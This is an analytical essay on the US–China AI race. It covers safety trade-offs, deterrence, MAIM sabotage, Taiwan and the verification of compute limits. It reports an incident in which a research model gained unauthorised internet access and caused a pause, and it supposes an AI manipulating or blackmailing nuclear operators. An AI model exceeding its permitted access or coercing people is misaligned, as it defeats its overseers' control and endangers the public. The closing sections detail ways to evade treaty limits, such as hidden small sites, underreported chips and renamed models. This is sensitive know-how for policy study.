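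CAISI, Epoch AI and others regularly publish estimates of how far apart the two countries are in AI. According to the model, such estimates can make both sides less careful if enmity is high. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity. Their result is about knowing a rival's capabilities, so it doesn't show that knowing about a rival's precautions would be harmful.

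The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some also improve the product, since customers want an AI that follows instructions. It also assumes the race ends when the first team builds its AI, but the follower would probably build its own some months later, and that system could cause a disaster too.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Amodei's case for an American lead is close to the formula *s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, AI's economic and military value would push both to keep going. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted that this might be "futile".

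The United States can get such a lead in two ways, and Amodei thinks some of each will be necessary. It can move faster, but then it has less time to be careful. Or it can hold China back, which is why he favours export controls.

The present lead is about four to eight months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. A pause that used a quarter of the lead, as in Amodei's example, would last one to two months. With the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, a quarter would be three to six months. If AI research speeds up equally in both countries, the same technical lead will last for less time. AI might speed up safety research as well, but some tests have to run for a long time, and people have to decide what to do about the results.

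Competition between American companies is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's closest rivals are Anthropic and Google, and it would probably fall behind both if it stopped for six months, long before a Chinese company caught up. Amodei replies that one law can bind all American companies, whereas nothing similar can bind the United States and China. But opponents of such laws argue that if America slows down, China will overtake it, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". So an American lead over China leaves time for safety rules, but the government still has to write them. The evaluations in the June order are voluntary, so a company worried about falling behind can decline.

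The follower's AI is also a risk. Suppose that each country's first very powerful system has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

If the United States uses its lead to reduce its own risk to 5%, the total is still:

1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%

If China then copies the American safety methods and also gets its risk down to 5%, the total falls to about 10%. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. A short Chinese lag is therefore an advantage for safety research, as long as American companies publish what they learn and Chinese companies want to use it.

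### Does trying to win create the race?

*The Manhattan Trap*, an essay by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have a strong motive to stop a project to build it before it succeeded, even at the risk of war. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. If the project succeeded, it would concentrate so much power that it could threaten democracy in the winning country.

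Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. A few made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose a country values joint restraint at 4, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, it should always race. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might lose control of its AI, the best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other country holds back. Restraint is better if:

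4p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 0.5

The two sides of this debate therefore disagree partly about how dangerous it would be to win. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the evidence of danger was strong enough to worry him, but not nearly strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop. He thought truly convincing evidence might change that. On this view, people who want a pause should focus on producing it.

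Critics also accuse supporters of the race of ignoring the *security dilemma*, in which measures that one country considers defensive look threatening to another, which responds in kind. If export controls increase both the American lead (*Δ*) and enmity (*e*) by half, the formula *s* = *Δ* ÷ *e* implies that the leader can take no more precautions than before.

There are signs that China is reacting to American moves. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in DigiChina that China drafted its previous five-year plan before the 2022 chip controls. The new plan is much more concerned with security and with overcoming shortages of critical technology. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) also reported in The Information that Anthropic's Mythos "spooked" DeepSeek, which had relied on its founder's money, into raising $7.4 billion. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so even a company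 that is careful about who gets its model can make its rivals hurry.

But American policy didn't create China's ambitions. Official plans to catch up in advanced technology go back decades, and Liang was talking publicly about building AGI before Mythos existed. Chinese AI companies also compete fiercely with each other. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang says far too many of them are building foundation models and predicts that only three or four will remain. These companies would probably be racing even if the two governments got on well. American pressure seems to have had less effect on what they want to build than on how much money and urgency China puts into AI.

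### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

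These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping. OpenAI stopped even though American competitors were close behind or ahead, and it kept its new safeguards after the pause ended. Dangerous failures also threaten the company that causes them, so even a company that cares only about winning has some reason to fix them.

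The pauses are weaker evidence for Amodei's view that a lead allows more safety. Together they lasted about 25 days, and the first affected only part of OpenAI's training. America's lead over China is much longer than that, but a company might accept such a short delay even without a lead. The September pause was also a reaction to something that had already gone wrong. A better test would be a pause of several months that a leading company chose before any accident, while its rivals continued.

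### Safety work in China

China has built up institutions for AI safety over the past two years. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the American and British safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has set up a safety working group, and that a major state-backed testing institution now covers frontier risks and agent safety. Several agencies also issued warnings about agents after one called OpenClaw spread. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT, a state-backed institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations.

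Most practical AI safety work in China addresses dangers other than a very powerful AI escaping control. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and on keeping politically sensitive material out of AI answers. The leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as regulatory compliance rather than as a research goal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

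Concordia AI also tests models itself. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating (*AI Safety in China*, 2026). This would be expected if developers put most of their effort into the problems that regulators and customers notice.

Some of the people Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip controls, which they said leave Chinese companies with less computing power for safety tests. This is probably partly true, given how short of chips the companies are. But companies that want American chips have an interest in making this argument, and a company that got more chips could use them to train a larger model instead of running more safety tests.

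The attitude of China's leaders seems to be changing. In DigiChina's July *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had referred to "loss of control" over AI specifically, for the first time as far as she knew. She cautioned that he may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control or reliance on Chinese technology.

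Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor, says that when Chinese models were far behind, officials thought the dangers of the most advanced AI were distant and did little about them. As the models approached the frontier, officials began to take those dangers more seriously, partly because they wanted other countries to see China as a responsible leader. Lu's explanation fits badly with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a closer race makes teams less careful. The teams in that model already understand the danger, whereas a government may only begin to understand it when its own companies have dangerous models.

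So far the change is mostly in what officials say, and Lu still describes China's requirements for foundation models as modest. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. That could conflict with Xi's support for open-source AI, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it.

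## What would happen if both countries had one?

Nuclear weapons would probably still deter the United States and China from attacking each other outright. The most dangerous time might come before both had a country of geniuses, if one government believed the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Two equal powers could keep each other in check, but that would not protect people from their own governments.

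### Amodei's case and Patel's replies

When Dwarkesh Patel asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter, Amodei began with the military balance. If attack is easier than defence, he said, either side could destroy everything, which would be like the situation with nuclear weapons but more dangerous. Uncertainty could also lead to war. He considers nuclear deterrence stable, but nobody could be sure which country's AI would win a fight. If each side thought it had a 90% chance of winning, a fight would be much more likely.

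Amodei also fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI would remove that limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and a model could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government. A chatbot that had known someone for years could change what that person believes.

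Amodei expects governments to negotiate rules, openly or tacitly, once AI gives a country a large military advantage, such as the ability to get into every computer system. He wants democracies to hold "the stronger hand" when that happens, but he doesn't think the leading country should simply take control.

Patel objected that the military argument would count against letting AI spread to anyone. Amodei answered that AI will spread eventually, but that the starting conditions matter. He is therefore arguing for a delay, and the value of that delay depends on what democracies can settle before China catches up.

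Patel also doubted that there would be a decisive moment. Three years earlier he had expected one within two or three years, but AI had kept improving and spreading instead. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby argued that if China is only three to six months behind, how quickly each country puts AI to use in its army and economy may matter more than who has the better model. His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, replied that no country could make up an 18-to-24-month gap by adopting AI faster. The present lag of about four to eight months is closer to the gap Mallaby described.

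Patel's last objection was that trade with the West since the 1970s has made more than a billion people in China much better off, although their government is still authoritarian. Isolation might not have changed that government either, since North Korea is isolated and still a dictatorship. A dictatorship may not need the best AI to stay in power. This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument about repression, because China already has models good enough for a great deal of surveillance. Export controls can't take those models away, though they can limit how many copies China runs.

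Amodei suggests selling authoritarian countries the medicines that AI discovers, but not chips or data centres. He thinks AI will make economic growth easy, while political freedom will remain hard. He also hopes people could one day have their own AI to protect them from surveillance, though he admits that many people once had similar hopes for social media.

### Why would either side attack?

The 90% example fits a theory of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things both sides want, so both should prefer to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon concluded that rational governments fight mainly because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both explanations to superintelligence and gives more weight to the lack of trust.

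Suppose two countries are in a dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects to gain 40 by fighting:

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

Any division that gives each side more than 40 is then better for both than war. But if each side believes it has a 90% chance:

0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

Each now wants at least 80, and there is only 100 to divide, so they can't agree. If the war would do 50 worth of damage to each side instead of 10, each would expect only 40 from fighting, even with a 90% chance of winning, and a bargain would be possible again. Amodei's example therefore leads to war only if both sides also expect the fighting to do them fairly little damage. They might expect that of a cyberattack, but not of a war in which the loser can still launch nuclear missiles.

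The two governments can't easily correct their estimates of each other's capabilities by sharing information, because each gains by hiding its weaknesses or exaggerating its strength. Also, if the United States proved that it could break into China's military computers, China would fix their security flaws. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons.

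Specialists disagree about whether faster progress would make such mistakes more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) includes several of their views. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so fast and open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, but so far American companies have become more secretive as they have sped up.

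Fearon's second explanation applies even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of winning today, but by next year new AI will give one of them a 95% chance. The rising country promises that its rival can keep 40 of the 100. Next year, however, the rival would lose by fighting:

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5

The rival would then have to accept almost anything, so the rising country would have no reason to keep its promise. The rival knows this and does better by fighting now, when it can still expect 40.

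This motive is stronger the more suddenly AI improves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares two cases. If the military benefits of AI arrive gradually, the trailing country has little to gain from attacking and can adapt. If they arrive abruptly, it may prefer an attack now to a worse defeat later. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a pace somewhere between these cases. That is fast enough to worry a rival, but it doesn't show that anyone is about to gain a decisive military advantage.

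Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either government would start such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and the attacker would risk nuclear war over computers that appear harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

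### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. As Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview, a first strike against a country with this ability would be suicidal. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends entirely on weapons that survive an attack.

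*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

smallest prize = (cost of attacking + chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of destroying the arsenal

Suppose a country loses 10 by attacking and another 500 if the other side retaliates. If it has a 50% chance of destroying the other side's arsenal, victory has to be worth at least 520 to justify attacking. At 90%, a value of 67 is enough. A country that valued victory at 100 would attack only if it was more than 85% sure of success.

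That is a very high standard when the target has many weapons. Suppose it has 200 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. Its chance of getting all of them is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Even an attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher would destroy them all only 82% of the time. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others. An AI might find one method that works against all the launchers, but a single kind of decoy might also fool it everywhere.

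**Submarines.** The United States, Britain, France and Russia rely heavily on missile submarines because they are so hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the newest American submarines would face technology their designers hadn't planned for. AI has begun to help search for materials that could make magnetic sensors more practical, but there is no confirmed breakthrough. Any new sensors would also have to cover huge areas of ocean, which would take ships, factories and time, and a rival would probably notice. China relies more on land-based missiles, so a better way to find mobile launchers would worry it more than a better way to find submarines.

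Fearon, who wrote a chapter in the RAND collection, doubts that even superintelligence could build a perfect missile defence. Nobody could test such a complicated system under realistic conditions before it had to work. A country that could no longer rely on missiles might also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

Amodei worries that AI could disable the satellites that detect missile launches, or influence the people who operate nuclear weapons. Fearon proposes preventing hacking by disconnecting nuclear control systems completely from outside networks. He has no solution for an AI that can brainwash or blackmail the operators, though he thinks a country facing such an AI would have bigger problems than its nuclear weapons.

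Fearon argues persuasively that a deliberate first strike would be hard to carry out successfully. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them, while the attacker has only one chance and can't rehearse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is gloomier, concluding that a race to AGI lacks the second strike that makes nuclear deterrence stable. But it assumes that the winner will completely dominate the loser, which is wrong if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities.

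Nuclear weapons are less useful against smaller or less obvious attacks. Amodei asks whether a government would really launch them to stop a swarm of drones. He adds that there might never be a clear moment to respond to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda.

A government could also act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its weapons, to respond faster. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system like this, called "dead hand".

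### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that countries deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a country that suffers a nuclear attack retaliates. Under MAIM, a country instead disables its rival's project before it succeeds.

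Each country would spy on the other's AI projects. If one country seemed to be trying to gain dominance, the other would warn it, then use cyberattacks to disrupt the project, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Since both governments would expect this, neither should try. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI designs its own successors without human researchers.

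In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that for this arrangement to stay stable, each side has to see roughly what the other is doing and know which actions would bring which response. Neither side should protect its data centres so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja think both sides' projects are vulnerable to sabotage now, because large data centres are hard to hide underground and security at most AI companies is weak. They regard the arrangement as temporary and think it could later support inspections.

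**Seeing the rival's progress.** *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Evidence from 2026 strengthens this objection. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would occupy less than a tenth of Colossus 2 for about six weeks. A satellite can show that the building is using power, but not what its chips are computing, and a better training method may leave no visible trace.

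The trigger is also hard to recognise. According to Huxiu, Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and nothing obvious will happen when that share passes 50% or 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague. The United States hasn't said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. But outsiders might not notice a company automating its research, as they would a national blackout.

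David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond with sabotage. Their answer is reasonable for now, because the speed-up so far has been fast but not fast enough to suggest days or weeks.

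**A reason to stop.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may decide to try anyway. If success is worth 100, and stopping and being sabotaged are both worth nothing, then trying is worth 10 on average even with a 90% chance of sabotage. MAIM could still work if a country that gave up fully automated research could keep the rest of its AI industry, or if trying brought punishment beyond losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that deterrence would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival.

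In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that he and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, are particularly concerned that sabotage may be unreliable and hard to trace. They argue that it can disable a project even if nobody finds out who was responsible. That is true, but secret sabotage is a poor warning. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim might blame its own software and try again.

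**Escalation.** In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not to stop it permanently. They warn that if companies learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike will be left. Companies have good reasons to improve their security, since thieves can exploit the same weaknesses as saboteurs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and other penalties for attacks on its AI industry. The United States could therefore end up trying to prevent the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

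MAIM would also involve targeting many data centres, because even Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has only about 3% to 4% of the computing power in the United States. Sabotage comes too late once a model is finished, because its owner can copy the weights to other sites. If both countries already had a country of geniuses, MAIM could at most discourage them from building something even more powerful.

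RAND researchers have suggested making it less dangerous to come second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise prefers restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack to prevent that success. This approach would still be useful after both countries had succeeded, but nobody knows which defences would work against AI that doesn't exist yet.

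### Taiwan

Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence offers little reassurance for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. China claims the island, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwanese factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

China would gain less from seizing Taiwan's chip factories than it might seem, because they need a steady supply of machines, parts and expertise from abroad. McGuire told Mallaby that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. Even if the factories survived an invasion, those companies' governments would probably cut off supplies to an occupied Taiwan at once.

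China could still slow the United States down by stopping production. Suppose a blockade ended all chip shipments from Taiwan throughout 2027. The United States would stay at about 37.5 million H100e. China might make about 1 million of its own, but it would probably lose access to the million or so that it rents abroad, and would stay at about 4.6 million:

37.5 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 8

The American lead in computing power would then remain eightfold instead of growing to about elevenfold. American companies would also keep their existing chips and models, so a blockade could not stop them from building a country of geniuses if they already had enough computing power. China would seem to gain little from a war that would badly damage its economy and might become nuclear.

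A longer interruption would help China more, especially after 2030. If Huawei reached Epoch AI's optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million H100e a year, it would need two or three years to produce as many as the United States has now. The American position would depend on how much chip production had moved out of Taiwan.

Export controls also change what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy the best Taiwanese-made chips, a war would have cut off their supply too. Now they get far fewer, and every improvement in China's own factories makes Taiwan's less important to them. The United States still depends on Taiwan's factories, which gives it a strong reason to defend the island, but that reason will weaken if it moves production home. This doesn't mean that China will invade because of chips. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and its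 leaders would have to weigh many other risks.

The most dangerous case would be if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage. They would then be choosing between a blockade now and a much weaker position later, the same problem as in Fearon's second explanation. A blockade would be a clumsy way to stop an American AI that was nearly finished, but frightened leaders might still try it.

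### Is one safer than two?

Some of Amodei's own arguments support the view that two such countries would be safer than one. He writes that if one military controlled a country of geniuses and no other country had anything comparable, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn", as in a war between humans and mice. He also says that defence against AI-designed drones, cyberattacks and propaganda will require AI of similar strength. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to argue that China needs its own country of geniuses.

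Amodei thinks it matters who has the advantage, and he trusts democracies more than the Chinese Communist Party. But he also worries about democracies, because an elected leader who wants to use the army against the public normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, while a drone army might need only a few. He therefore wants democracies to ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. The United States would have to make these rules work while its government had more power than any before it and no foreign rival could stop it from breaking them.

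A monopoly could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States reduce the risk of preventive war by showing rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. Rivals would need only enough confidence in this to see war as the worse choice.

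Some American statements make that harder. In his January essay, Amodei raised the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. Patel said this seemed to imply that the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist. Amodei replied that he had been exploring the idea without necessarily endorsing it, and that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government could cause instability. His reply might do little to reassure a government that feared for its survival.

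Chinese officials and researchers tend to describe the danger as exclusion. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wants the best AI to be open and cheap, shares that worry. This concern differs from the argument for a balance between two powers, because a world with one American and one Chinese country of geniuses would still exclude almost everyone else. China's government also has an obvious interest in opposing an American monopoly, and it has said little about how it would behave if it were ahead.

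The strongest argument for having two powers concerns relations between states. If each can defend itself, neither can dictate terms to the other, and neither has to attack for fear of permanent defeat. But two rivals create more opportunities for miscalculation and accidents than one dominant power would. A balance of power also wouldn't protect people from their own governments. Amodei compares the result to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers can't defeat each other but each represses its own population. If the United States didn't have a monopoly, it would have less power to abuse, but China's government would have more power over its own people.

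The United States may not be able to keep a lasting monopoly. China is only months behind, so keeping one would probably take successful sabotage or an attack on Chinese data centres, either of which would risk retaliation.

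## Could the two governments agree on limits and check them?

The two governments could probably check a limit on very large data centres, but they could not reliably check a ban on training models like the best of 2026, because a small hidden site is enough to train one. So far they have agreed to neither. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that no major military action should start without a person being involved.

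### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't define control or arrange any inspections, and their statement covered no other weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The September summit produced the most on AI. Days before it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York on AI and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the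 United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The governments don't even agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

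Nobody has said publicly which incidents would require a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that it's unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. OpenAI's September accident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, shows why the threshold is hard to set. A government that reported every such case would reveal how advanced its companies' secret models were, but if it reported only disasters, it might warn its rival too late.

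In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This may be the easiest part to carry out, because a country that learns a better safety test benefits from using it at home even if its rival does not.

### What Shenzhen produced

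Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

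The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control, while Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account doesn't mention a military agreement. It is compatible with the American account, but the public evidence for a specific military promise is Bessent's description. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

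The meeting did not change the chip controls. The Chinese account doesn't mention chips, and Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had announced its new limits on renting chips abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) also found no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths.

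The AI dialogue was also due to hold its next session in November. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions one.

### What an agreement could limit

| Limit | How to check it | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Inspections and computer logs at large sites | Train at a small secret site |
| Number of chips | Factory and customs records, serial numbers | Smuggle chips or underreport production |
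| Military uses | Inspections of weapons and their software | Change the software afterwards |
| Theft and sabotage | Investigation after an attack | Hide who was responsible |

Promises about military use are the easiest to make but nearly the hardest to check. A drone that waits for a person's order to attack can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other in minutes. Such promises can still be useful, because commanders have their own reasons to keep a machine from starting a war.

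The precedent for an agreement on theft is discouraging. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Either government could also break a promise not to sabotage data centres, and such a promise would rule out the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and his colleagues propose as a deterrent.

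To limit chips, the two governments would have to agree on what each gives up. If both countries froze their totals, China would have to accept an eightfold disadvantage. If both had to stay below China's 4.6 million H100e, the United States would have to switch off about 33 million. A cap on the size of training runs is easier to negotiate because it can be the same for both.

### Ways to check

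Only a few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory. American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile factories in a similar way under a treaty on medium-range missiles. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Chips are harder to count than missiles because many of them don't work. If half of SMIC's dies work and it reports that only 49% do, it can hide one working die in fifty. Across Huawei's entire 2026 output, that would be about 18,000 H100e. Inspectors could catch some of this by counting memory too, since a cheat would then have to falsify two companies' records.

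**Satellites and electricity.** Satellite images can show a large data centre's buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but they don't give a precise chip count. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Meters on the power lines would narrow this range if the host country allowed them.

**Inspections.** Inspectors could read serial numbers and trace the cables between chips, but they would need records to find out what the chips were computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the saved fingerprints.

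Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose that 1% of the chips at a site are secretly working on a forbidden model. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for chips the inspectors know about, because they can't draw a sample from a building nobody has declared.

A chip could contain a circuit that helps verify its location by answering coded messages from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than about 26 milliseconds. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply might only mean that the network is slow. Other circuits could record how much computing a chip does, or stop it working unless both governments renew its licence.

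Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, so they would be unlikely to trust a tracking device designed in America. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the design. The tens of millions of chips already in use would also lack the device. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink, but anyone cheating would need only a few thousand of them.

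### A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been legal under this limit, so it would roughly freeze training at its present scale.

An inspector at a declared site such as Horinger would see enough chips to break the limit in about six weeks. In the main stage of training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange data constantly, so their power use and network traffic follow a regular pattern. The pattern is different when chips serve customers, because demand rises and falls during the day and the chips work in smaller groups. But reinforcement learning is largely text generation, so it looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could also stop just below the limit and continue training the model under a new name, so the treaty would have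 to count all the computing that went into a model's predecessors.

Still, cheating at Horinger would be risky. A developer with a year to spare could use a much smaller site instead:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 9,100 H100s

About 3,600 of Nvidia's newer B300s would do the same work in about 50 racks. The site would need about 11 MW, including cooling, if it were as efficient as Colossus 2. With Huawei's chips, it would need about 14,000 H100e and 40 MW at the 23% utilisation that Cunningham's figures imply. Many factories use that much electricity, so the operator could put the computers in an industrial building and bring in power without attracting attention.

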